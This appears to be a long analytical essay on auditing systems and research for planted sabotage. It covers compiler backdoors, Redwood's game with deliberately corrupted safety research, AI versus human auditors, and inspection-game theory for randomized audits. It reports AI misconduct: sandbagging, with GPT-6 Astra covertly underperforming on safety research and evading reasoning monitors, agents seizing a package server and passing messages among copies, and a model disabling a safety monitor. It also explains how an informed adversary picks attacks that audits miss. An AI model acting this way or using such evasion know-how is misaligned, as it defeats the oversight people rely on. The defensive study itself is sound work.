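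An attacker can alter a program's source code, its compiler or the machine that builds it. GitHub's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* mentions an attack on the build process of Webmin, a tool for managing servers, and tampered copies of Apple's Xcode programming tools that put backdoors into whatever developers built with them. A developer using the tampered Xcode could review every line of source code and find nothing, because the compiler added the backdoor afterwards. Rebuilding the program with the same tools would reproduce the backdoor, so the developer needs a second set of tools from an independent source.

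OpenAI's agents came close to this position when they took over Artifactory, the company's package server. If an auditor had checked a test machine against the packages on that server, the agents could have controlled both the machine and the packages.

An adversary can also leave the system untouched and alter only the original it is compared with. Moos did this when he changed the design files of sound chips. In a real audit, the same trick could lead a company to reject sound chips, or to "restore" a clean server from a tampered copy and so install the backdoor. Auditors who find a difference should therefore check both the system and the original for changes.

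The people and agents under audit should not be able to change the original. Before paying for a microscope, Dorschel and colleagues recommend strictly controlling access to design files, protecting them against tampering when the designer submits them, and logging every change. For a server, the owner can store the hashes of approved files with a separate team, where administrators can read but not overwrite them. This protects the original only from the day the hashes are stored. If an intruder had already tampered with the files, the hashes will match the tampered versions, so an auditor also needs to know when someone last checked the original and against what.

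## Redwood Research's 2026 game with deliberately corrupted research

The blue team in the chip study could compare each chip with its design file, but an auditor of a new research project has no such reference, because nobody knows the right answer until someone has done the work honestly. At Redwood Research, one person therefore did the work twice, once honestly and once with planted flaws, and auditors saw only one version. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors could barely tell corrupted projects from honest ones. When a project contained a planted flaw, the auditor fully identified it about one time in six.

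The researchers worry that AI companies plan to hand much of their research, including safety research, to AI agents, and that an agent with its own aims could then corrupt the experiments meant to keep such agents in check. Models can't yet do every research task alone, so a human expert played the saboteur. In *Evaluating Whether AI Models Would Sabotage AI Safety Research* (2026), Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested whether models sabotage research without being instructed to. According to Shenoy and colleagues, the study found no spontaneous sabotage in the deployments it covered. However, when models were given work in which sabotage was already under way, they sometimes continued it.

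### Ten questions, answered twice

A neutral team acted as referee and chose ten AI safety questions that called for entirely new experiments and that one person could answer in less than two weeks. One question was whether telling a model to adopt another model's identity changes its behaviour.

The same expert did all the research. For the honest version, they answered each question as well as they could. Then, knowing the honest result, they started again and tried to make the project reach a different main conclusion. There were 10 honest projects and 12 corrupted ones, because three questions had two corrupted projects each and one had none. In both versions, software logged the researcher's commands and file changes, but not their thoughts or their conversations with AI coding tools.

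The saboteur gave the referee a list of the 33 planted flaws. The auditors' instructions described four kinds of sabotage: unsuitable experiments, errors in the code, misleading presentation of results, and experiments that answer a different question from the one assigned. Shenoy and colleagues classed 17 of the flaws as major, meaning nobody could reach the right conclusion without correcting them. The other 16 did less damage, such as wasting part of the budget.

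The flaws changed the answers in the reports. Three AI models compared each corrupted report with the honest one on a scale from 0 (the same answer) to 10 (the opposite or an invented answer), and the average scores ranged from 5.3 to 8.9.

Knowing the honest result gave the saboteur an advantage that an attacker working on a new question would often lack. Before six of the honest experiments, three or four researchers, including the saboteur, predicted the answers to the main questions. They got about 40% fully right and 33% wrong. The saboteur also wrote sabotage plans before seeing the honest results. Plans exist for ten of the corrupted projects. After seeing the honest result, the saboteur dropped their top idea in five of these and added a new major flaw in seven.

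The poor predictions matter to auditors too. If honest results often surprise experts, a surprising result is only weak evidence of sabotage.

### Ninety minutes with full records

Twenty-five people with varying experience of machine learning made 104 audits, 55 of corrupted projects and 49 of honest ones. Nobody audited two versions of the same experiment. The auditors had the final report, the code, the results and the logs. They also had two audits of each project by Claude Opus 4.8, could use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026, and could run as many experiments as they liked. (The first 11 audits took place with fewer of these aids, but leaving them out hardly changes the results.)

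Auditors had 90 minutes of active work for each audit and could stop the clock while an experiment or an AI agent ran unattended. They were told that each project had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, each auditor estimated the probability of sabotage and made five guesses about its mechanism, with a fix for each.

The median estimate after 90 minutes was 54% for corrupted projects and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, and no threshold separated the two groups well.

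| Estimate at which the project counts as flagged | Audits of corrupted projects flagged, out of 55 | Audits of honest projects flagged, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 (82%) | 36 (73%) |
| 50% | 30 (55%) | 17 (35%) |
| 54% | 28 (51%) | 15 (31%) |
| 70% | 12 (22%) | 10 (20%) |

At the 70% threshold, auditors were almost as likely to flag an honest project as a corrupted one. Their estimates were also slightly less accurate, by average squared error, than answering 50% every time.

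The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have been guessing, which would give 0.5, or their suspicion may have been moderately useful. The interval is wide because there were only ten experiments and the same people did several audits each. The AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.56 after an hour, so more time may have helped a little, but the interval for the total improvement runs from −0.13 to 0.24.

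Auditors did not consistently improve with practice either. After each audit they learned whether the project contained sabotage and what it was, so they could have picked up the saboteur's habits. However, few people did enough audits to show whether practice helps.

Some of the false alarms may have been useful because they caught honest mistakes. Shenoy and colleagues deliberately let the honest researcher work quickly, with little time to check for mistakes, because real research is like that. An auditor who found a serious honest mistake might well have suspected sabotage. Finding out how often this happened would have required rerunning the experiments with each proposed fix, which the team did not do. The 35% false positive rate at the 50% threshold therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which the auditor had found a real mistake.

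### When suspicion and identification come apart

An auditor's guess counted as a full identification if it described the flaw precisely enough that the proposed fix would remove it. A vaguer description of the right area counted as a partial identification. Two automated graders marked the guesses, and a person resolved their disagreements.

The results depend on whether one counts the flaws each auditor found or the flaws at least one auditor found. In the table, an "opportunity" is one auditor examining a project that contains one particular flaw.

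| Result after 90 minutes | Opportunities, out of 155 | Planted flaws, by the best result any auditor achieved, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully identified | 27 (17%) | 14 (42%) |
| Partially identified | 14 (9%) | 3 (9%) |
| Not identified | 114 (74%) | 16 (48%) |

Major flaws were only a little easier to find than minor ones. Of the 55 audits of corrupted projects, 32 did not even partly identify any major flaw, and only 8 fully identified all of them.

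In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified a major flaw, a training setting that was much too low, and the fifth partly identified it. None of them found the other two major flaws. The saboteur had accidentally exposed the first flaw late in the project by testing other values of the setting, expecting the remaining flaws to hide any difference. The results improved noticeably, which led the AI audits and then the human auditors to the problem.

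Auditors can also identify a flaw without judging sabotage likely. Another corrupted project omitted the one approach that would have worked. One of its three auditors fully identified this omission, but all three put the probability of sabotage below 50%. A laboratory that investigated only projects rated above 50% would not have investigated this one.

The auditor's judgement may have been reasonable, since an honest researcher could overlook the same approach and the omission alone isn't evidence of motive. But the research's conclusion was wrong either way, so anyone relying on it needed to know what the error was more than whether the researcher was honest.

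The confidence levels stated in the reports gave readers little help in telling correct guesses from wrong ones. On corrupted projects, 64 guesses with a stated confidence matched a planted flaw and 195 did not, or about three wrong guesses for every right one. This count used a looser rule than the one for full identification. The median confidence was 30% for the guesses that matched and 20% for those that did not, with a large overlap.

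Some auditors also came closer to the right answer in their first report than in their last. Between the two, 11 full or partial identifications disappeared and 6 full ones became partial. Shenoy and colleagues can't say how much of this is due to auditors changing their minds and how much to uneven grading. A referee who reads only the final report will miss anything the auditor found earlier and dropped.

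### Why a second audit helps

Different auditors found different flaws, so several audits together found more than any single audit. Shenoy and colleagues measured this with an identification score, giving each flaw 1 if it was fully identified, 0.5 if partially identified and 0 if missed. When they combined audits of the same project, they kept each flaw's highest score.

| Human audits combined | Average identification score |
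|---|---|
| One | 21.9% |
| Two | 33.9% |
| All available (three to six) | 47.0% |

A second audit would have raised the score to about 39% if every flaw had been equally hard to find and the auditors had worked independently. The actual gain was smaller, which is consistent with some flaws being easy for most people to find and others being hard for everyone.

These scores assume that someone can pick out the correct guesses. Suppose two auditors each name one real flaw and four harmless oddities, with no overlap. The combined score credits them with both flaws, but the person in charge has ten guesses and doesn't know which two are right. The graders in the game could check guesses against the saboteur's list, but a laboratory would have to test them one by one.

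One flaw gives direct evidence that picking the right guess is hard. The Opus 4.8 audits supplied to auditors under the main rules fully identified it, but no human auditor reported it even in part. The supplied audits alone scored 28% on major flaws and 20% on minor ones, while the people who received them scored 25% and 18%. The auditors evidently found some flaws that Opus had missed and dropped others that it had found. Only 21 of 93 free-text answers about useful tools mentioned the supplied audits, although auditors may have read them without saying so.

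Short audits by several people looked better than a long audit by one. Three 30-minute reports together scored 39% on major flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute report. But each report contained five guesses, so some of the gain may come from having 15 guesses instead of 5. The auditors also knew they had 90 minutes and may have spent the first 30 differently than they would have in a short audit. These times exclude writing, which could take up to 45 minutes per report.

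### AI auditors and human auditors

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the projects to nine AI models. Each model audited every project twice, using a different procedure each time. In one, four sub-agents (separate runs of the model) looked for sabotage from different angles, and a fifth threw out any finding that would not change the main conclusion. In the other, seven sub-agents each nominated the most important thing to check, and the model then investigated two or three of these in depth.

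The table shows the three models that the researchers highlight. The human figures include the AI help that the auditors had.

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Score with half credit for partial identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27.3% | 31.8% |

All three models did better than people on every measure, but the differences are uncertain. Fable 5.1 led people by 14.4 percentage points in full identification (95% interval −6.0 to 33.9). The intervals for the other two models also include zero, as do those for the AUROC. When the researchers resampled the ten experiments, each model had a higher identification score than people at least 94% of the time. The data support little more than the conclusion that the models are probably better than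 people at identifying flaws and possibly better at detecting sabotage.

The conditions also differed, mostly in favour of people. The human auditors could run experiments, ask AI agents for help and learn from feedback after each audit, while the AI auditors could do none of this. But the human auditors couldn't use Fable 5.1 or Astra, which came out after the cut-off date for their tools. The researchers had also developed the AI procedures on the first four experiments. When they left those four out, the human AUROC fell to 0.51, Astra's was 0.75 and Fable 5.1's was 0.79, so tuning on the early experiments doesn't explain the AI auditors' lead.

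The comparison is therefore between teams of newer AI models and individual people with older AI tools. It doesn't show how well people would do with help from Fable 5.1, or how well leading specialists could do. Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better, although experience had no clear relation to performance among the 15 auditors who described theirs.

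An earlier benchmark had similar results. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports that people reached an AUROC of 0.65 after reading agents' records for an average of 103 minutes, while the best AI monitor reached 0.87.

Weaker models did no better than people in the Redwood game. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12% on major flaws. Models with higher general capability tended to identify more flaws (the correlation across the nine models was 0.84), so later models may well do better. OpenAI has already released two, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

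A person paired with Fable 5.1, a strong AI auditor, scored 52% on major flaws, slightly lower than two Fable 5.1 audits (56%) but higher than two people (38%). People did fully identify one flaw that every AI auditor missed entirely. When the researchers combined the reports from every person and model, 13 of the 33 flaws, including 5 major ones, still had not been fully identified.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the three best auditors here, has a known problem with safety research, which matters to any organisation that has to trust AI auditors. OpenAI gave it matching programming tasks, some presented as safety research and some as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety tasks and about 16% for the capabilities tasks, according to OpenAI's report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.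 It often did not tell the user that it was holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Still, every project in the Redwood game was safety research, so the same tendency could have lowered Astra's score. Nobody has tested whether it did. GPT-6.2 Astra may be harder to check than its predecessor because, according to thezvi, it is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

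### The attacks that nobody identified

In the main game, the saboteur had to corrupt every project they were given, even when the opportunity was poor. A real saboteur could do honest work most of the time and attack only when the chances were good. To gauge how much this would matter, Shenoy and colleagues used ratings the saboteur made after finishing each corrupted project and before seeing any audits. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, with low numbers for sabotage the saboteur expected to be hard to find.

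The saboteur's ratings were moderately accurate. Across the 11 rated projects, they had a correlation of 0.53 with the human identification scores. Three AI models predicted those scores better, the best with a correlation of 0.71, so an AI saboteur might be able to make similar judgements.

The researchers then asked what the results would have looked like if the saboteur had kept only the attacks rated 0.7 or lower. Three projects remained, but two were nearly identical, so the researchers counted them as one attack, which left two out of ten.

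| | All ten rated attacks | The two rated hardest to find |
|---|---|---|
| Identification score, people | 24.7% | 0% |
| Identification score, average of nine AI models | 27.0% | 0% |
| AUROC, people | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, average of nine AI models | 0.62 | 0.64 |

(These identification scores give major flaws three times the weight of minor ones, so they differ slightly from those above.)

No person or model identified any of the flaws in these two attacks, even in part. People still ranked these projects as more suspicious than the honest ones more often than they did the other corrupted projects, so the human AUROC was higher than for the full set. Among the models, Astra's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and Fable 5.1's rose from 0.72 to 0.77.

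Two attacks are far too few for a general conclusion. Auditors who could identify something in most such attacks might still fail twice by bad luck. By the usual calculation, two failures in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 84%. The rise in suspicion is equally weak evidence, because a few auditors who disliked one project for unrelated reasons could have produced it.

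The selection was also hypothetical and came after the saboteur had built every attack. It doesn't show that the saboteur could have spotted the good opportunities before doing the research, without knowing the honest result. A real saboteur who abandoned a half-finished attack would also leave traces in the logs, and nobody tested whether auditors would notice them.

The analysis shows that the saboteur's choice can affect auditors' suspicion differently from their success at identifying the flaw. An audit that stops a project whenever suspicion is high might have caught these two attacks, but one that acts only when auditors name a flaw would have missed both.

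### Planted flaws in published code

Several of the same researchers previously worked on *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (Gan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting and fixing sabotage in the code of machine-learning projects. The benchmark starts from existing code, whereas the game starts from a question and covers the whole project, from the choice of experiments to the final report.

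Shenoy and colleagues give two reasons for moving on from benchmarks of this type. The code comes from published work, so an AI auditor may remember the correct version from its training. Such tests may also restrict the saboteur to small code changes, which would rule out some of the sabotage that is hardest to find, such as a well-written experiment that tests the wrong thing.

A benchmark that includes fixing covers a step missing from the game. Redwood's graders judged whether a proposed fix was aimed at the right flaw, but nobody applied the fixes to see whether the project then reached the right conclusion. The deceptive fixes to cloud configurations show why this step matters, since a model received the exact warning and could still leave the flaw in place.

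### What carries over to configuration audits

The difference between suspecting that something was planted and identifying it should also apply to audits for entrenchment, because it comes from the auditor's task and not from anything specific to research. A referee should score suspicion and identification separately, and should not assume that an auditor who finds one plant has found the rest.

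Omissions are likely to be hard to find in both fields. In one of the AI procedures, a sub-agent listed what a sound project should contain and then looked for what was missing. An auditor could do the same for a service by listing what it needs to start, run and recover without help. The configuration auditor has an advantage because the change history contains the lines that were deleted, such as the old timer in the billing example, while a researcher's failure to try the right method may leave no record.

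The figures from the Redwood game should not be applied to configuration audits. The game's auditors had to judge every choice in a project because there was no approved correct version, whereas a configuration auditor can compare the system with a baseline and ignore whatever matches. Finding an administrator account that appears in no approved record is closer to the chip study. Auditing an engineered dependency that a manager has approved is closer to the Redwood game, because the change is in plain view and the auditor has to judge whether its stated purpose makes sense. A single detection rate for configuration audits would hide this difference.

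Honest faults complicate both research and configuration audits, but they are more regular in configurations. An open firewall port looks much the same in every company, so a scanner can list all such ports and the operators can close them before the audit begins. Research mistakes are often specific to one project. The effects of a configuration change are also easier to predict. Terraform's plan lists them in advance, while Redwood's researchers predicted only about 40% of their honest results fully correctly. An unexpected result is therefore stronger evidence of tampering in a configuration audit, although the plan won't show that billing can no longer start by itself.

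An engineered dependency also has to keep working to entrench anyone. The scheduler must start the invoice run every night, and each run leaves a record of which service called which. A research saboteur, by contrast, needs to mislead the reader only once. Some sabotage of working systems is even easier to see, because it is visible in the code. In audits Anthropic has published, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off the monitor's detection functions instead. Anthropic's researchers say the main limitation of their work is its focus on such overt sabotage.

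The configuration auditor's greatest disadvantage is the number of systems to check. Auditing 10,000 systems at 90 minutes each would take 15,000 hours. If 1% of them contained a plant and the auditors performed as they did in the Redwood game at the 50% threshold, they would flag about 55 systems with a plant and 3,435 without one. No organisation could investigate that many flags with the same care.

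No two of Redwood's ten research questions were alike, so they couldn't be checked by comparing them with each other. But if a company builds a thousand servers from the same files, software can compare them in minutes and pick out the one that differs. The auditors can then spend their 90 minutes on the few changes that software can't explain. If the red team puts the plant in the shared files, however, someone still has to read those files.

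## How to model an adversary that knows the audit procedure

An informed adversary knows some or all of the audit procedure and chooses what to plant accordingly. For example, an adversary who knows that software compares a company's servers with one another has good reason to leave the individual servers alone and look at the files they share.

The red team in the chip study placed its changes at random, so the blue team's 92.5% detection rate is an average over many kinds of change. Auditors can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, to calculate how far a detection rate can fall when the adversary chooses which changes to make.

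### Five levels of knowledge

| What the adversary knows | What the adversary can choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the audit | A plant and a place, without regard to the audit |
| The written policy | A kind of plant that the policy does not cover |
| The schedule and scope | A system outside the scope, or a time when nobody is auditing |
| Past findings | A kind of plant that earlier audits seldom found |
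| A copy of the audit, to test plants against | The particular plant that the copy does not flag |

The levels need not come in this order. An employee may have read last year's findings without knowing the date of the next audit.

An adversary at the lowest level still has habits, so treating the entrenchment they plant as random is reasonable only if those habits are unrelated to what the audit does well or badly.

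The written policy describes what auditors should check but not how well they check it. Past findings help an adversary judge this, but an ordinary audit report lists only what the auditors found. A report on a red-team exercise is more useful to an adversary because it also lists what they missed.

How much a copy of the audit helps an adversary depends on whether the audit misses the same plants every time. A scanner always gives the same result for the same file, so one with 90% sensitivity always misses the same tenth of plants. An adversary who can test as many plants as they like will eventually find one it misses, and the scanner's sensitivity against that adversary is then zero. But if an auditor has a 90% chance of finding any given plant, independently in each audit, a rehearsal doesn't help the adversary predict the next result. Human auditors are somewhere in between, since those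 in Redwood's game differed in what they found but all missed some of the same flaws.

Anyone can download Checkov, so an adversary who learns that a company relies on it has a copy of that part of the audit. The company can keep its additional rules private, but it should not count on them staying that way.

### Inspection games

The theory began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. He noted that the other side may tamper with the pool being sampled to make detection less likely.

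von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains and extends Dresher's game. There are two players, an inspector and an inspectee, and a number of time periods. The inspector has fewer inspections than periods. In each period the inspector decides whether to inspect while the inspectee decides whether to break the rules, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The inspectee sees each inspection and can count how many are left. If a violation and an inspection fall in the same period, the inspector catches the inspectee and the game ends.

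Suppose a company can afford one audit in the next twelve months, and an adversary wants to make a forbidden change that lasts a single month. If the company always audits in June, the adversary will choose another month. The company therefore needs a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. By von Stengel's formula, a company with *n* months left and its one audit unused should audit this month with probability

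1 / (*n* + *b*)

where *b* is the adversary's penalty if caught, divided by the gain from succeeding. If the audit is still unused in December, the company carries it out then. With no penalty (*b* = 0), the probability is 1/12 in January, 1/11 in February if January passed without an audit, and so on, which gives every month an equal chance. If the penalty is as large as the gain (*b* = 1), each month from January to November has a chance of 1/13 and December has 2/13.

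An adversary who sees the audit take place in March knows that the next nine months are safe. The formula already accounts for this. With no penalty, an adversary who must act at some point in the year has a 1 in 12 chance of getting caught, whether they act in January or wait for the audit to pass. If they wait, the audit may still not have come by December, when they would have to act.

*On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. When the smuggler has to act once, *k* inspections in *n* periods catch the smuggler with probability *k*/*n*, and neither player needs to use what they learn during the game. This version fits a red-team exercise because the red team has agreed to plant something and can't choose to plant nothing.

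Timing matters most for temporary changes, such as the red team's firewall exceptions at the federal agency. Location usually matters more than timing for persistence and engineered dependencies, which have to last.

The inspectee may also supply the information that the inspector relies on. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a game because an inspectee who wants to conceal something can manipulate the data. An auditor who asks a system's operators for a list of its accounts is relying on data that the operators could manipulate.

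### Why an auditor may gain by announcing the odds

Telling an adversary about an audit in advance can help the auditor. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, assumed that the inspector could announce a mixed strategy in advance, while the other player could not openly threaten to break the rules because they had promised to obey them. This gives the inspector an advantage when both sides prefer no violation to one that is caught.

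In a small example, an audit costs a company 10, and an unnoticed plant costs it 100. The adversary's payoffs are on a separate scale, where it gains 1 from an unnoticed plant and loses 3 if caught. We assume for now that an audit always finds the plant in time to prevent any damage.

If the company announces nothing, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The adversary would plant something if the company never audited, and would stay honest if it always did, which would make the audits a waste of money. In the only stable outcome, the company audits 25% of the time and the adversary plants something 10% of the time. At these rates, neither has a reason to change. The adversary's expected gain from planting is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as from doing nothing. The company pays 10 if it audits and loses an average of 10% × 100 = 10 if it doesn't.

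Now the company announces that it will audit 26% of the time, and the adversary believes it. Planting something would bring the adversary an average loss of 0.04, so it doesn't. The company's average cost falls from 10 to 2.6, although it audits almost exactly as often as before.

The company announces only the odds and must keep the result of each random draw secret until the audit starts. It must also make its promise to audit at those odds believable, because once the adversary gives up, every audit looks like a waste of money. It could let an outside referee make the draws and publish them afterwards.

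Imperfect audits make deterrence harder. The chance of getting caught is the chance of an audit multiplied by the audit's sensitivity, and in this example it has to exceed 25% to deter the adversary. With a sensitivity of 60%, the company must audit more than 42% of the time. With a sensitivity of 10%, even constant auditing would not be enough.

In von Stengel's version with a committed inspector, the inspectee obeys the rules only as long as inspections remain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspectee who knows the procedure will comply even when inspections can produce false alarms.

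von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a general result for games of this type. A player who commits first to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibrium where both players choose at the same time. This does not settle whether an auditor should always commit. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, compare committing first with waiting to see how much wrongdoing there is and adjusting enforcement to it, and they find that commitment is sometimes the worse choice. An auditor who can see early signs of tampering may do better to keep some effort in reserve.

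### *Audit Games*

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies these ideas to audits inside organisations. In its example, a hospital wants to detect employees who look at patients' records without good reason. The hospital can audit only one of several targets, such as individual record accesses. It sets the probability of auditing each target, and the employee, who knows these probabilities, attacks the target with the greatest expected benefit.

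The hospital also sets a punishment. If it audits target *i* with probability *p*, an employee who attacks that target can expect

*p* × (*A* − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*

where *A* is the employee's gain from attacking an audited target, *U* is the gain from attacking an unaudited one, and *x* is the punishment. A severe punishment also costs the hospital something, for example because employees work less well when they are afraid. To find the best policy, the hospital takes each target in turn and works out the best combination of probabilities and punishment that would lead the employee to attack it. It then uses the best of these solutions. Blocki and colleagues provide a method that computes a policy as close to the best as the user wants.

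One approach is to assume that the adversary knows the audit policy. An adversary may work it out by watching audits, and a principle in computer security holds that a defence should still work when its design is public. Encryption methods have to meet this standard, and arguably audits should too.

Two of their assumptions fit hidden plants badly. The first is that an audit of the right target always finds the violation, and the second is that outsiders, such as journalists or a government agency, discover every violation the audit misses. An auditor may look directly at a plant and miss it, and the plant may never be discovered. More recent theory has not fully solved this problem. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies but leaves noisy or partial checks to future work.

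The same team's *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several audits at once, each restricted to certain targets. A manager may, for example, audit only their own staff. In the billing example, if the finance systems team audits only billing and another team audits only the scheduler, the engineered dependency between the two could have no chance of being audited, even if both teams work carefully.

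### Three hiding places

A simpler model allows for imperfect audits. Suppose a red team can hide one plant among a company's administrator accounts, in its firewall rules, or in the links between its services. Auditors who inspect the right place find the plant 90% of the time among the accounts, 60% in the firewall rules and 10% in the links (these figures are invented). The red team values the three places equally, and both sides know the detection rates.

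If the auditors inspect all three places and the red team chooses among them at random, the auditors find (90% + 60% + 10%) / 3, or about 53%, of plants. An informed red team always chooses the links, so the auditors find 10%.

Now suppose the auditors have time for only one place. Let *p* be the probability that they inspect a given place and *s* their sensitivity there. They find a plant in that place with probability *p* × *s*, and an informed red team picks the place where this product is smallest. If the products differ, the auditors can raise the smallest one by moving some probability to it from a place with a larger one. In the best policy, all three products are therefore equal. Call their common value *V*. Then *p* = *V*/*s* for each place, and because the three probabilities add up to 1,

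*V* = 1 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.1) = 1 / 12.78 ≈ 7.8%

The auditors should inspect the accounts 8.7% of the time, the firewall rules 13.0% and the links 78.3%. They will find 7.8% of plants wherever the red team hides them. No policy can guarantee more, because the red team can choose its hiding place with the same three probabilities, and then the auditors find 7.8% whichever place they inspect.

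| Policy | Plants placed at random | Plants placed by an informed red team |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect all three places | 53% | 10% |
| Inspect only the accounts | 30% | 0% |
| Inspect one place, each equally likely | 17.8% | 3.3% |
| Inspect one place, with probability in proportion to 1/sensitivity | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The policy that does best against an informed red team does worst against one that chooses at random. If some adversaries know the audit policy and the rest choose at random, inspecting only the accounts finds more plants overall than that policy does until about 74% of adversaries are informed. But a policy that never changes is the easiest to learn, so the informed share may not stay low.

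If the auditors had time for a second inspection, their guaranteed chance of finding the plant would rise from 7.8% to 10%. They would always inspect the links and would choose at random between the accounts and the firewall rules for the other inspection. A third inspection would add nothing, because a red team that hides its plant in the links would still escape nine times in ten. To raise the guarantee above 10%, the company needs a better way to check links. The next table shows the effect of raising one sensitivity by ten percentage points.

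| Improvement | All places inspected, random red team | All places inspected, informed red team | One place inspected, informed red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 10% | 7.8% |
| Accounts, from 90% to 100% | 56.7% | 10% | 7.9% |
| Firewall rules, from 60% to 70% | 56.7% | 10% | 8.0% |
| Links, from 10% to 20% | 56.7% | 20% | 12.9% |

A company that looks only at its average would see no difference between the three improvements. Against an informed red team, only the better check on links makes much difference. When the auditors inspect one place, a very small improvement to the check on links helps 81 times as much as an equal improvement to the check on accounts, because the effect is proportional to 1/*s*². A better check on links may still be a poor investment if it costs far more than 81 times as much as a better check on accounts.

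The model treats each sensitivity as fixed, but auditors can often raise it by spending longer on one place. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* examines how an inspector should divide time between two inspectees. When each additional hour adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should spread the hours over both. When each additional hour adds more, the inspector should spend all the hours on one inspectee, chosen at random. Suppose auditors find 20% of the plants in a system in five hours and 60% in ten, perhaps because they need the first few hours just to understand the system. If they spend all ten hours on one of two systems, chosen at random, they find 30% of plants on average, whichever system the plants are in. If they split the time equally, they find only 20%.

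### When the assumptions fail

**The payoffs are unknown.** The best inspection policy can depend heavily on how much each hiding place is worth to the adversary. Suppose a plant in the links is worth half as much as one in the accounts or the firewall rules, and the auditors want to minimize the adversary's expected gain. They should then never inspect the links. If they inspect the accounts 40% of the time and the firewall rules 60%, they find 36% of plants in either place. The adversary keeps 64% of the full value on average, more than the 50% it would get from the links. But if all three places are actually worth the same, the adversary uses the links and the auditors find nothing.

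The policy that guarantees 7.8% does not depend on payoffs, because it gives the same detection rate everywhere. It may waste effort on places that no adversary wants, but a mistake about an adversary's motives can't push the rate below 7.8%. Von Stengel found that, in a game about the timing of inspections, the inspector's best policy likewise does not depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or how much each is worth, as long as the ratio of penalty to reward stays the same.

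**Penalties may not deter an AI.** Nobody could have fined the agents that broke into Hugging Face, though their operators could revoke their credentials. Losing access might or might not deter an AI agent. If the penalty in the earlier deterrence example is zero, an adversary gains by planting something unless the audit is certain to find it, and announcing the odds no longer saves anything.

However, the case for random audits does not depend on deterrence. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, says an inspector aims to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. The 7.8% guarantee concerns only detection and requires no penalty. In the twelve-month example, removing the penalty only changes December's chance of an audit from 2/13 to 1/12. A red team also faces no real penalty, so an exercise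 can measure detection but provides almost no evidence about deterrence.

**Real adversaries misjudge what auditors will find.** The saboteur in Redwood's game, for instance, was only moderately good at predicting which flaws would be hard to find. Suppose the auditors inspect all three places, and the adversary correctly picks the links 70% of the time and otherwise picks the accounts or the firewall rules with equal probability. The auditors would find about 30% of these plants, roughly midway between the figures for an informed red team and a random one. The worst case is therefore too pessimistic for many adversaries.

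The model can also be too optimistic, because it includes only places that the auditors have thought of. If there is a fourth place that they never inspect, or where their check finds nothing, an adversary who knows about it escapes every time. A red team can discover such a gap only if it may choose places that aren't on the auditors' list.

**Many copies of one model may act alike.** Suppose a hundred copies of an AI agent run on a hundred systems, and every copy hides its plant among the accounts. If the auditors make one draw and inspect the same kind of place on every system, they have only an 8.7% chance of choosing the accounts. If they choose them, they find about 90 plants; otherwise they find none. If they draw separately for each system, they find about eight plants on average and will almost certainly find at least one. If they share that finding, they can check the accounts on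 every system, so the similarity between copies helps them.

The similarity between copies becomes dangerous when their plants are identical and the check always gives the same result on the same input, because a scanner that misses one copy's plant will then miss all hundred. For the same reason, finding a hundred identical plants is little better evidence of an audit's sensitivity than finding one. Copies can also share what they know. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in hundreds of repositories, so what one agent discovered about the defences could have reached many others.

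### Volkswagen's emissions software

In all these models, the adversary decides what to do before the audit begins, but an adversary can also adapt during the audit, as Volkswagen's cars did. The company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 contained such software, which US law calls a defeat device.

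In the standard laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. *Information*, the criminal charge against the Volkswagen engineer Liang, says the software recognised such patterns. The motive, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, was that Volkswagen's engineers had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American limits and also attracted enough customers.

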